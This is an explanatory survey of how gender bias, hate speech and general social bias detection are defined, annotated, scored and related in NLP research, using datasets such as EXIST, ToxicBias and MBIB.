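# Gender bias, hate speech and general bias as separate detection tasks in natural language processing

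## What the three tasks ask and how a text gets its label

Gender bias detection, hate speech detection and general bias detection are three tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In each task, a program called a classifier reads a text and gives it a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Online platforms use such classifiers to find posts for moderators to check. Researchers have also built them to audit the web text that companies use to train AI models, and to review library and archive catalogues. The tasks share much of their data and vocabulary but sort sentences differently, as four invented examples show.

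| Invented sentence | Gender bias? | Social bias of any kind? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are so naturally caring that Anna is bound to be a wonderful nurse." | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| "The successful applicant will choose his own team." | Yes | Yes, if the definition covers wording | No |
| "Find the Muslims in this town and beat them until they leave." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You are an idiot and nobody wants to hear about your boat." | No | No | No |

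General bias detection means deciding whether a text treats or portrays people unequally because of their social group. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) counts three things as unequal treatment: derogatory terms for a group, stereotypes (including flattering ones), and other abuse aimed at people because of their group. The task often also includes identifying the target. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system first decides whether a text is biased and then identifies which of nine listed characteristics the bias concerns.

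Gender bias detection asks the same question about one characteristic, gender. A single pronoun can make a sentence biased. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, label "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work" as biased, because "his" refers to any programmer, and "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work" as unbiased. Bias can also be present without depending on any particular word. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, discuss an archive's description of Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor who found it hard to keep up her career as a young married mother. The description contains no insults or openly stereotyped wording, but a reader could take it to assume that marriage and motherhood rule out medicine. Havens and colleagues accept that some readers will see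 bias there and others will not.

Many gender datasets are narrower than this. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a widely used collection of 20,000 posts for detecting sexism, which they define as abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or combined with another characteristic. The compliment about Anna would probably count, since their scheme has a class for backhanded compliments, but the job advert would not. Doughman and Khreich complain that most public datasets before theirs treated sexist statements as the only form of gender bias.

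Hate speech detection is the task of deciding whether a text attacks or degrades people because of a group they belong to, though definitions differ on the details. The remark about the boat attacks somebody, but not for belonging to a group, so it is only offensive language, which several hate speech datasets label separately.

### Bias in a text and bias in a model

Most of the literature on "bias" in the same field uses the word in a second sense. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023), in *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, distinguish the two senses. In machine learning, bias can mean a model's preference for one class over another, whereas in work on texts it means the prejudice that a text communicates. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes social bias in language models as disparate treatment of social groups, or disparate outcomes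 for them.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of a language model that rates "He is doctor" as more likely than "She is doctor". Neither sentence is biased, so a detector of biased text should flag neither. The bias is in the model, which gives the two sentences different probabilities, and reading either sentence alone would not reveal it.

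The two kinds of research sometimes use the same datasets. Majumdar and colleagues assembled 46,781 texts from twelve datasets to test detection, and some of those datasets, such as CrowS-Pairs, were built to test whether models prefer stereotyped sentences. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one more biased than the other. Majumdar and colleagues kept only the more biased sentence of each pair, because the comparison doesn't establish that the other sentence is unbiased, and it may still be biased.

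### From a pile of posts to a set of judgements

A classifier usually learns from examples that people have labelled, so what it detects as hate speech or bias depends on how those examples were chosen and labelled. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content. At 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 posts would contain about 20 abusive ones, far too few to learn from, so dataset builders search for posts that are likely to be abusive. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Keyword search was the most common method, used in 73 of them. Others gathered comments sent to pages or people that attract abuse (26) or posts by selected high-profile users (25), and many combined methods.

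Kirk and colleagues used six methods to select posts from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They chose some posts because they contained a sexist keyword, drew some in equal numbers from each band of scores on an existing toxicity classifier, and chose others because two classifiers disagreed sharply on them. In the finished dataset 24% of posts are sexist, but this share does not measure how common sexism is on either platform, because it depends on how the posts were selected.

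Search results also limit which kinds of bias a classifier can learn. Searching for slurs, for example, would not find the job advert. Doughman and Khreich searched Google for sentences using a template of an occupation followed by a gendered pronoun. They noticed that questions ("How often does a programmer update his skills?") were the richest source, because people who ask them rarely have a particular programmer in mind.

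The researchers then write annotation guidelines, which give definitions and instructions to the people who will label the posts. Kirk and colleagues' guidelines include definitions, clarifying notes, examples and borderline cases. But for 23 of the 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues found no reported definition of what the annotators were looking for.

Several people then label each post. Kirk and colleagues trained 19 women as annotators after they had passed a screening test of 200 posts, and three of them labelled each post. The labels can depend on who the annotators are and how strictly they must follow the guidelines.

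### Measuring agreement

Before anyone merges the judgements it is worth knowing how far they agree. The share of posts on which annotators chose the same label is easy to compute and often misleading. If nearly every post is harmless, two people who label almost everything "not hateful" without reading it will agree nearly all the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, therefore recommends statistics that correct for chance. One of the most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing answers:

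alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two annotators label ten posts. They agree that one is hateful and that seven are not, and they split on the other two. Observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.20. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20 (4 "hateful", 16 "not hateful") would differ. The two-label formula in *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19), or about 0.34. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.34, or 0.41. The annotators agreed on 80% of the posts, but much of that agreement was expected because the "hateful" label was rare. If they had agreed on four hateful posts and four that were not hateful, and split on two, raw agreement would still be 80% but alpha would be 0.62.

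Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, applies the same idea to agreement instead of disagreement: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

There is no accepted threshold for good agreement. James notes that the scales commonly used to label scores "moderate" or "substantial" are still contested, and that low agreement can come from vague instructions, poor training or a question on which people really differ. High agreement also needs careful interpretation. Doughman and Khreich report an alpha of 0.75 among nine annotators and take it as a sign that their data are clear and unambiguous, but the sentences all followed one narrow grammatical pattern, and most of the annotators already knew the classification scheme. The score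 shows that trained people can agree on the generic "he", but it is little evidence of whether they would agree on the description of Dr Anderson.

### Turning several answers into one label

Most datasets combine annotators' judgements of a post into one gold label, which serves as the correct answer in training and scoring. Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 used additional annotators, and eight used meetings to settle disagreements. Nine excluded the posts on which annotators disagreed, which makes the data more consistent but removes the hard cases. Kirk and colleagues sent a post to experts whenever the three annotators did not all agree on whether it was sexist.

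The alternative is to keep the annotators' disagreement. EXIST, a yearly competition in which research teams build systems to identify sexism in the same data, scores entries both ways. If four of six annotators call a tweet sexist, its soft label is 0.67, and a system does best by predicting that share. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) explains that for a hard label, more than three annotators must choose the same answer. A tweet that split six annotators evenly would have no hard label and would be excluded from the hard scoring.

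Labels also come in different formats, and the choice of format limits what a dataset can record.

- A binary label is a yes or no. Of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 stop there.
- A multi-class label is one choice from several that exclude each other, such as "hateful", "offensive" or "neither" (24 datasets). A post that insults Muslim women has to go under religion or under gender.
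- With multi-label annotation that post can carry both (4 datasets). In the collection of Majumdar and colleagues, roughly 12% of the biased texts target more than one characteristic.
- Hierarchical labels go from a general question to finer ones (54 datasets, 43 of which begin with a yes or no). Kirk and colleagues first separate sexist from other posts, then divide the sexist ones into four categories and those into eleven types.

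A positive label can mean different things in different datasets. In EXIST's binary task for tweets, the label "sexist" covers tweets that are sexist themselves and tweets that describe or criticise someone else's sexism. Only a later label distinguishes harassment from a report of it. Evans and colleagues faced the same problem when they merged nine datasets under the labels "biased" and "non-biased". They counted as biased everything labelled "hate" or "offensive" in one Twitter dataset. If the remark about the boat had been in that dataset with an "offensive" label, a classifier would have learned it as an example of bias.

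### Training and scoring

Researchers then split the labelled posts into separate sets. Kirk and colleagues used 14,000 for training, in which a program adjusts itself until its output matches the gold labels as closely as possible, 2,000 for choosing between versions, and 4,000 for the final test. The test is meaningful only if those posts are new to the classifier. Majumdar and colleagues removed 3,657 near-duplicates for this reason, while the EXIST organisers drew their test tweets from later months than their training tweets and took only one tweet per author.

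Datasets can also shrink after publication. To protect privacy, many researchers publish only tweet IDs, so others must download the text again. When Evans and colleagues looked up the IDs from three datasets, one of which had also published the text, 45.6% of the tweets were no longer available on Twitter. In one of the two datasets that gave only IDs, the number of tweets labelled as racist had fallen from 1,970 to 12. Two teams that report using the same dataset may therefore have trained on rather different texts.

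Like raw agreement, the share of correct answers can be high simply because one label is much more common than the other. In Kirk and colleagues' test set, 970 of the 4,000 posts are sexist, so a program that always answers "not sexist" is right 76% of the time but finds no sexist posts. Researchers therefore count three outcomes: true positives (posts correctly flagged), false positives (posts wrongly flagged) and false negatives (posts missed).

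precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier flags 1,000 test posts and 700 are sexist, its precision is 0.70. If the test set contains 970 sexist posts in total, its recall is 700/970, or 0.72, and its F1 is 0.71. A program that flags nothing has a recall and an F1 of 0. With more than two classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the scores to get macro F1.

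Classifiers tend to score lower when they must make finer distinctions. Kirk and colleagues' best baseline reached a macro F1 of 0.82 on whether a post is sexist, 0.59 on the four categories and 0.32 on the eleven types. A shortage of examples probably explains part of the drop, since the training set has only 56 direct threats. The EXIST organisers also point out that F1 penalises confusing two kinds of sexism as heavily as confusing sexist text with harmless text.

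A large language model can now label a post from a written instruction alone, without being trained for the task. However, *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that different models often disagree markedly about the same content. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested such models in place of the classifiers from 24 published papers on many subjects. Their main model matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Where it fell short, the most common cause they assigned was a labelling convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate speech dataset, for example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The model applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels. Adding such conventions to the instructions raised scores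 by only 2.5 points on average, so they explain at most part of the shortfall. Models used this way still depend on gold labels for evaluation, because their answers are scored against them.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree on four points about these tasks, one of which is whether any task contains another. Evans and colleagues hold that hate speech is always a form of bias, but not the only form, which would make hate speech detection part of general bias detection. Gender bias detection seems to be another part, though some definitions don't fit this arrangement.

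Researchers also differ on how to treat the speaker's intent. It appears in 36% of the definitions that Wang and colleagues could find. Kirk and colleagues left intent out of their categories because it is hard to gauge, whereas EXIST has a separate task for identifying it.

The groups covered also vary. Evans et al. and Majumdar et al. both use nine characteristics, but only Evans et al. include profession, and only Majumdar et al. include physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Some datasets count any group defined by a characteristic such as gender or race as protected, while others count only groups that are not dominant.

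The last dispute is about how to label a text when annotators disagree. A dataset can use the majority's judgement, an expert's, or that of the people the text targets, or it can keep every annotator's answer.

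## Gender bias as one part of general bias detection

Gender bias detection can be treated as a subtask of general bias detection, which covers every characteristic that defines a social group, including gender. For example, a job advert that assumes a male applicant and a call to beat the Muslims of a town are both biased, but a gender bias detector should pick out only the advert.

People who build resources for detecting gender bias often see their work as one part of general bias detection. In *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text*, Hitti, Jang and colleagues (2019) hoped eventually to extend their dataset to race, religion and sexual orientation. Doughman, Khreich and three colleagues (2021) planned to add racial and ethnic bias to their catalogue of gender biases.

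### Deriving the general label

The labels that Majumdar and colleagues use make the argument easy to state formally. They give each text nine yes-or-no labels, one for each characteristic, and call a text unbiased if all nine are "no". Let b_gender(x) be 1 if text x is biased about gender and 0 otherwise, and define b_race(x), b_religion(x) and the rest in the same way. The general label B(x) is the largest of these values:

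B(x) = max { b_gender(x), b_race(x), b_religion(x), ... }

B(x) is therefore 1 if the text is biased about at least one category. For the job advert, b_gender is 1, so B is 1 whatever the other labels are. For the call to beat Muslims, b_religion is 1 and b_gender is 0, so B is also 1. B alone does not show which of the two texts is biased about gender.

Nine yes-or-no category labels allow 512 combinations. The general label B is 0 only when all nine are "no", and 1 for the other 511 combinations. A researcher can therefore compute general labels from category labels, but to recover the category labels from the general ones, someone must reread the biased texts.

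The rule holds only if both tasks use the same list of categories and the same definition of gender bias. A text that belittles plumbers can count as biased for Evans and colleagues, who include profession as a category, but not for Majumdar and colleagues, who do not. Similarly, if the general scheme counts only insults and stereotypes, B can be 0 for a text that a gender specialist would mark as biased.

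The rule also applies to correct labels, not to a program's guesses. If nine detectors each wrongly flagged 2% of unbiased texts, and their mistakes were independent, the combined detector would wrongly flag about 17%.

### Datasets with no target, one target or several

Evans and colleagues sort datasets by whether the labels identify a target category. They call the first kind "binary", which is a little confusing because these datasets may have three or four labels.

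- **Binary** datasets record that something is wrong with a text but not which category it concerns. The Davidson dataset, a collection of about 24,000 tweets, has the labels "hate", "offensive" and "normal".
- **Single-target** datasets cover one category. The English dataset for Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) has almost 4,000 tweets. Annotators marked each as misogynistic or not, and sorted the misogynistic ones into five types, such as stereotypes and attempts to justify abuse of women.
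- **Multi-target** datasets cover two or more categories. StereoSet covers gender, race, profession and religion. One of its items begins with a remark that many people live in Ethiopia. The continuation that describes them as thin and good at distance running has the label "stereotype".

In the notation above, a binary dataset gives only B, a single-target dataset gives one of the b values, and a multi-target dataset gives several. These differences make merging the datasets risky. For example, a tweet that the AMI annotators marked as not misogynistic may still be racist, so it cannot safely be treated as unbiased.

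Binary datasets cause the opposite problem. When Evans and colleagues merged their nine datasets, they gave the label "b_none" to biased texts with no known category. These make up 51,947 of the 81,289 biased texts in their largest collection, and some of them surely concern gender. One sample tweet from the Davidson dataset has no gender label, although it contains a slur for women that Evans and colleagues list in their definition of bias. A classifier trained on this collection learns to exclude such tweets from the "gender" class.

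Researchers can also narrow a dataset with several targets to a single target. The Waseem-Hovy dataset originally covered both sexism and racism, but so few of its racist tweets were still available that Evans and colleagues removed them and treated the rest as a single-target dataset about gender.

### Gender bias in a benchmark of media bias

*Introducing MBIB* (Wessel, Horych and colleagues, 2023) places gender bias in a wider scheme, the Media Bias Identification Benchmark (MBIB), which is a set of tasks for comparing programs that detect slanted or prejudiced reporting. Wessel and colleagues identified twelve candidate tasks from 322 publications. One was "group bias", which covered gender, racial and religious bias. They dropped group bias and kept its parts to avoid repetition, then dropped religious bias because they had found only one paper on it. They also left out framing effects,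 which overlap with linguistic bias, leaving nine tasks.

| MBIB task | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Linguistic bias | Slanted choice of words or sentence structure |
| Text-level context bias | One-sided criticism, inflammatory words or omissions within an article |
| Reporting-level context bias | Which events and sources journalists choose |
| Cognitive bias | Which articles readers choose and which sources they trust |
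| Hate speech | Hatred of a group, or language that aims to degrade or offend |
| Fake news | False claims presented as true |
| Racial bias | Negative or positive portrayals of racial groups |
| Gender bias | Underrepresentation or negative portrayal of one gender |
| Political bias | A text's political leaning |

Only eight of the nine tasks have data, because Wessel and colleagues found no usable dataset for reporting-level bias. The gender task combines four datasets with 33,121 texts in total, and their example of gender bias is the remark "For a woman that is good." Their definition is broader than this material because it includes underrepresentation, which a single sentence can hardly reveal. Detecting it requires counting who appears across many articles.

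MBIB supports treating gender bias as a form of group bias, which is close to what other work in this literature calls social bias. The benchmark as a whole is broader, since a false story or a partisan headline need not concern a social group. Its tasks also share data. RedditBias, a dataset of Reddit comments, supplies texts for linguistic bias, hate speech, racial bias and gender bias, so listing gender bias and hate speech separately does not make them mutually exclusive. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, describes gender bias as ranging from subtle sexist remarks to outright hate speech.

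### Kinds of gender bias in text

Hitti and colleagues define gender bias in text as words or grammatical constructions that imply an inclination or prejudice against one gender. They divide it into structural bias, which is visible in the grammar or in a keyword, and contextual bias, which depends on what the reader knows about gender roles. "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaign" is contextual because the writer assumes that senators have wives, although the grammar is unremarkable. "All boys are aggressive" is also contextual because it is a stereotype about behaviour.

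Their main structural type is "gender generalization", in which a gendered pronoun refers to someone whose gender is unknown, as in "A teacher should always care about her students." The sentence "A boy will always want to play with his ball" is stereotyped but isn't a gender generalization, because "boy" already gives the gender.

Since this type has a grammatical form, a program can search for candidates. Hitti and colleagues began with coreference resolution, which works out which words in a sentence refer to the same person. They then discarded a sentence if:

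- the linked words included no gendered pronoun;
- they included a personal name;
- they included a noun that is itself gendered, such as "actress", which the program checked against dictionary definitions;
- they were all pronouns.

They ran these filters on nine texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books, including the *Federalist Papers*, scouting handbooks and a beekeeper's manual. Of 55,966 sentences, 1,627 passed, and labellers confirmed 808 of those as gender generalizations. The yield depended heavily on the kind of writing. Labellers confirmed 64% of the candidates from a book of business advice but only 27% of those from the *Federalist Papers*. A trial on film reviews produced mostly noise, because reviewers write about particular actors and characters. Each of the 1,627 candidates received three accepted judgements, and all three agreed for only 637.

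Doughman and Khreich built on this scheme and assigned a detection method to each subtype. They also released data or word lists for four of the subtypes.

| Subtype | Example | Detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Generic "he" | "The client should receive his invoice in two weeks." | A classifier that learns from labelled sentences |
| Generic "she" | "A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest." | A classifier that learns from labelled sentences |
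| Explicit marking of sex | "Chairman", "cameraman" | Look-up in a list of 145 terms |
| Gendered neologisms | "Man-sip" (a large gulp of beer) | Look-up in a list of about 500 new coinages |

Their scheme also includes stereotypes, hostile and benevolent sexism, demeaning metaphors and old sayings. They recommend trained classifiers for all of these. The 2021 version had more entries, including putting men first in pairs such as "brothers and sisters".

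The methods differ because each kind of bias appears differently in text. "His" is harmless in most sentences, so a program has to work out whom it refers to, whereas it can find "chairman" by matching words against a list. To build that list, Doughman and Khreich took 86 terms from a United Nations guide to gender-sensitive language and used word embeddings, which represent words with similar uses by similar numbers, to find 8,600 candidates. They kept a candidate if it contained "man" and an annotator approved it. For the neologisms, they filtered Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary.

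Word lists are quick but imprecise. A term such as "chairman" is biased under Doughman and Khreich's own definition when it refers to someone of unknown gender, but a list cannot distinguish "We must elect a chairman" from "John Reed, the chairman, spoke first." The rule that a new term must contain "man" would also exclude "seamstress", which Hitti and colleagues give as an example of the same bias.

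### Generic "he" as a counterexample

English third-person pronouns mark gender but not religion, race or age. Generic "he" therefore has no obvious counterpart in the other categories, and a scheme designed to cover all these categories may omit it.

The definition that Evans and colleagues use, which includes derogatory terms, stereotypes and other abuse, does not clearly cover the sentence about the client's invoice. The sentence contains no insult, and there is no common stereotype that clients are men. Annotators would need instructions to stretch "stereotype" to cover the assumption that a person is male until shown otherwise. Without them, a gender specialist labels the sentence b_gender = 1 and a general annotator labels it B = 0, which the formula rules out.

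Doughman and Khreich count some texts as biased that Evans and colleagues do not, at least on a narrow reading of the latter's definition. This shows that these two schemes conflict, but it is weaker evidence against treating gender bias as part of general bias, because the conflict disappears once the general scheme adopts the broader definition of gender bias.

General bias detection could be broadened to cover more gender bias without making an exception for gender. A form with a field for "Christian name" treats one religion as the default, much as "chairman" treats men as the default. Only the use of a gendered pronoun for everyone is specific to gender. Majumdar and colleagues' general scheme already covers links between occupations and genders that stereotype, erase or exclude people, and about 13% of their texts come from three datasets about such links.

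The practical problem, a shortage of labelled examples, is harder to remove. When Doughman and Khreich published their data in 2022, they knew of no other public labelled dataset of generic pronouns. The datasets that Evans and colleagues merged consist largely of abuse, harassment and stereotypes, so a classifier trained on them would have few if any labelled examples of a biased "his". It would probably miss such sentences, with little effect on its overall score. If 20 of 1,000 biased test texts contained generic pronouns, a detector that missed all 20 could still reach a recall of 0.98. Wessel and colleagues found gender bias to be among the easier MBIB tasks for their models, but none of the four datasets for that task is a collection of generic pronouns.

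Researchers also cannot easily turn data about other groups into data about gender. Evans and colleagues considered creating new examples by swapping one group's name for another's, but decided against it. Changing "All Muslims are terrorists" to "All girls are terrorists", for example, turns an existing stereotype into an equally sweeping claim that matches no prejudice people hold.

Gender bias detection therefore needs its own data and, in part, its own methods. It can still be a subtask of general bias detection, because different kinds of gender bias also need different data and methods. For example, Doughman and Khreich recommend a trained classifier for "his" and a word list for "chairman", although both are gender bias. But a good score for a general bias detector does not show that it detects gender bias.

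### Texts about gender and another category

A text can be biased about both gender and race. The formula covers this case because B is 1 when one or more category labels are 1. In the texts Majumdar and colleagues studied that target more than one characteristic, gender appears most often with sexual orientation or race. They found that models consistently performed worse on texts with several targets than on texts with one.

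Evans and colleagues allow only one label per text, so they cannot record such combinations. The Dynamically Generated Dataset, one of the datasets they merged, has separate labels for hatred of Black women, Asian women, Muslim women and other combined groups. Evans and colleagues mapped Black and Asian women to "race", Muslim women to "religion" and gay women to "sexual orientation". Only the plain label for women became "gender". The general label is still correct after this mapping, but the gender label is wrong for every text that attacks Black women as women. Evans and colleagues say they could not account for combined identities because they relied on existing resources, but this dataset did record those identities before they mapped its labels to single categories.

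Allowing two labels solves most of this problem, but not all of it. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way a person's identities combine into an experience that none of them explains alone. Evans and colleagues mention the caricature of the "Angry Black Woman", which is not a stereotype of women in general or of Black people in general. An annotator who checked only for those two general stereotypes might find neither, and the formula would then give B = 0 for a plainly biased text. Guidelines can prevent this by stating that a stereotype of Black women counts under both gender and race.

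The two labels are still ambiguous. Majumdar and colleagues assign the gender and race labels to a joke that wishes death on women and, separately, on Black people. The caricature would receive the same labels. A special label for Black women would distinguish the two, but nine categories make 36 possible pairs, many of which would have very few examples.

### Gender datasets from 2025 and 2026

Several recent datasets label gender bias on its own. For *BiaSWE*, Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) worked with experts from the social sciences and humanities to label misogyny in Swedish. *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) introduces the first sexism dataset for Hausa, a West African language. Hausa datasets on hate speech and offensive language already existed, which again suggests that broader data do not necessarily include what a gender bias detector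 needs. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) uses data from the 2025 EXIST competition, which also have labels only for sexism.

De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, present FineMuSe, a set of 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts. Annotators first decided whether a video was sexist, using its speech and images as well as its text. They could then assign a sexist video to one or more of four types:

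- stereotypes;
- denial of inequality and rejection of feminism;
- discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity;
- objectification.

These labels also stand alone, but "sexism" here covers more than gender. A video that attacks gay men can count as sexist, whereas Evans and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues would both put it under sexual orientation. Majumdar and colleagues put bias against transgender people under gender, while Evans and colleagues put it under a separate category, gender identity. Someone adding FineMuSe to a general collection therefore could not simply rename "sexist" as "gender". Some of the sexist videos might not even count as biased under Evans and colleagues' definition, which requires derogatory terms, stereotypes or abuse. De Grazia and colleagues count criticism of feminism as sexist, and a video could criticise the movement without any of these.

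Other recent work treats gender as one category among several. Majumdar and colleagues include it among their nine characteristics. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) introduces StereoBias, whose categories are race, religion, profession, gender, socioeconomic status and "Others". The last category is useful because it covers biased texts about unlisted groups. The dataset uses sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relabelled by hand for both bias and stereotyping because earlier researchers had found the original labels inaccurate.

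In this small group, the wider schemes reuse existing English datasets, while the teams working on Swedish, Hausa and Spanish videos concentrated on sexism or misogyny. A team can use a stand-alone label and still treat gender bias as one part of general bias detection. Kukk and colleagues, for example, present their misogyny data as a contribution to bias detection in languages with few resources. In the formula, such a dataset fills in b_gender, or something close to it, and leaves the other values blank. Another team could later label the same texts for race and religion, but until then the label "not sexist" is no evidence that a text is free of other biases.

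## Whether hate speech is always a form of bias

Evans and colleagues hold that all hate speech is biased, but that some biased texts are not hateful. A single hateful but unbiased text would disprove the first claim. Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, say that such texts exist, though they agree that a text can be biased without being hateful.

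### How the inclusion follows from the definitions

Evans and colleagues use the definition of hate speech from the Founta dataset, a collection of 80,000 tweets. The definition covers language that expresses hatred of a person or group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult a group's members, because of an attribute such as race, religion or gender. They define bias as derogatory terms, stereotypes or other abuse aimed at people because of their group.

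Hate speech counts as bias mainly because of the clause about other abuse. "Gay people make me sick!", one of their examples, contains no slur and states no belief about what gay people are like, but it counts as bias because it is abuse aimed at a group. Any text that attacks people because of their group meets that clause.

Without the clause on abuse, the definition of bias would not cover all hate speech. "All girls are terrorists", for example, insults a group because of its gender but matches no existing stereotype, so it would not count as bias if bias consisted only of stereotypes. Under the full definition, it is biased because it is abusive. Evans and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a mere generalisation, which suggests that they sometimes have the narrower definition in mind.

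The two definitions also need the same list of attributes. The borrowed definition of hate speech gives its attributes as examples, while the definition of bias has a closed list of nine. A post calling for attacks on homeless people might therefore count as hate speech but not as bias, because the list of nine omits socioeconomic status. Lengthening the list would easily close this gap.

Their experiments don't test whether hate speech is always a form of bias. When they merged their datasets, they changed every "hate" or "hateful" label to "biased", so no text with a hate label could end up as "non-biased".

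### The overlap account and the ToxicBias dataset

Sahoo and colleagues describe social bias as a preconceived belief for or against particular social identities, and hate speech as an explicit comment expressing hatred of an individual or a group. They say that hate speech always carries negative sentiment, whereas bias can be favourable. They give "All Asian people are bad drivers" as an example of bias without hate speech. Their example of hate speech without bias is a comment that calls Donald Trump the devil and accuses him of hating Black people, Hispanics, Muslims, gay people and Asians.

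They built their dataset, ToxicBias, by looking for social bias in data that others had collected to study toxicity. They began with about two million comments from a public competition on detecting toxic language, each scored for attributes such as insult, threat and obscenity. Only the "identity attack" attribute seemed useful for finding bias, so they kept comments that scored at least 0.5 on it.

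Two annotators then independently labelled each comment as biased or neutral. For each biased comment, they also recorded the category, the target and the implied prejudice, such as "muslims are violent". They looked only for negative bias, on the grounds that only negative bias can harm the target group. Their agreement on the first 2,500 comments, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.643, and an expert settled the disagreements.

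| Label | Comments |
|---|---|
| Biased | 4,325 |
| Neutral | 1,084 |
| **Total** | **5,409** |
| *Categories of biased comments* | |
| Race | 2,202 |
| Religion | 1,573 |
| LGBTQ | 576 |
| Gender | 358 |
| Political | 218 |

The category counts add up to more than 4,325 because some comments belong to several categories. Gender appears in only about 8% of the biased comments.

Many comments were hard to label, and Sahoo and colleagues explain how they handled several kinds.

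| Kind of comment | Example | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A statement that Trump called Mexicans rapists and drug dealers | Biased | Repeating the claim is as harmful as making it |
| Unclear reference | A remark that could mean the colour white or white people | Neutral | The context is missing |
| Sarcasm about one's own group | A remark that "us nasty white folks" need re-education | Neutral | The writer is mocking their own group |
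| Sarcasm about another group | A joke that Islamic State loves the West | Biased | It shows prejudice against Islam |
| Insult to a famous politician | A crude joke about Trump | Biased | Trump represents a political group |
| Insult to an unknown person | "You Johnny are a white hating racist." | Neutral | Johnny is not a well-known leader |

The quotation rule ignores the commenter's intent, while the sarcasm rules depend on it. Sahoo and colleagues also say that some labels depend on the speaker. For example, one comment uses a racial slur while complaining that nobody hears about what Black people live through. They would call it unbiased if an African American wrote it and highly offensive if anyone else did. But the annotators had no information about who wrote the comments, so they could not reliably apply this rule.

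The selection of comments also affected what classifiers learned. Because about 80% of the comments were biased, few examples mentioned a religious or ethnic group harmlessly. Sahoo and colleagues trained one model that flagged "Quran is a holy book" as biased. After they added 7,219 counter-narratives, which are replies that rebut hateful claims, the model labelled the sentence correctly.

### Is the comment about Trump hate speech?

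Under most common definitions, hate speech is not always a form of bias. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) defines hate speech as an attack on a person or group based on attributes such as race, religion or sex.

The comment fails that paper's test because it attacks Trump for his alleged hatred of others, not for his race, religion or sex. It also fails to meet a definition from a 2018 survey that Sahoo and colleagues themselves quote, which requires an attack on groups based on specific characteristics. Some definitions are narrower still. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, quotes the definition behind an Italian dataset, which covers only immigrants, Muslims, Roma and individual members of those groups.

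The comment calling Trump the devil would be a better candidate for hate speech if it were read as an attack on him as a politician and political affiliation were added to the list of attributes. But it should then also count as biased under the rule Sahoo and colleagues apply. They include political bias among their five categories, and they labelled the crude joke about Trump as biased because he represents a political group.

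The comment about Trump is a counterexample only if hate speech includes hatred of any individual for any reason, not just hatred of people because of their group. Evans and colleagues' own short definition allows this broader meaning. So does one reading of the definition they borrow, because its grammar leaves unclear whether the phrase about attributes applies to hatred or only to insults. On that reading, a furious message to a landlord could be hate speech without being socially biased, and neither category would contain the other. But hate speech would then include many personal attacks that researchers usually label as offensive language.

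The distinction also has practical consequences. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) argues that systems that mistake criticism of sexism for sexism may penalise the people who challenge abuse. A classifier that learned to treat the comment about Trump as hate speech could make the same kind of mistake with other accusations of racism.

### What the neutral comments show

The 1,084 neutral comments are not clear evidence for the overlap account, because Sahoo and colleagues did not label them as hateful or not hateful. All of them had high identity attack scores, but such a score indicates that a comment denigrates an identity, which is not the same as a hate speech label. Under the paper's rules, the neutral class includes ambiguous remarks, self-mocking sarcasm and insults to unknown individuals, few of which would meet a group-based definition of hate speech. It might also include attacks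 on groups outside the five categories, such as disabled people.

Some of the neutral labels were borderline. If each annotator marked about 80% of the comments as biased, a kappa of 0.643 implies that they disagreed on about 11% of all comments, which is more than half as many as were labeled neutral.

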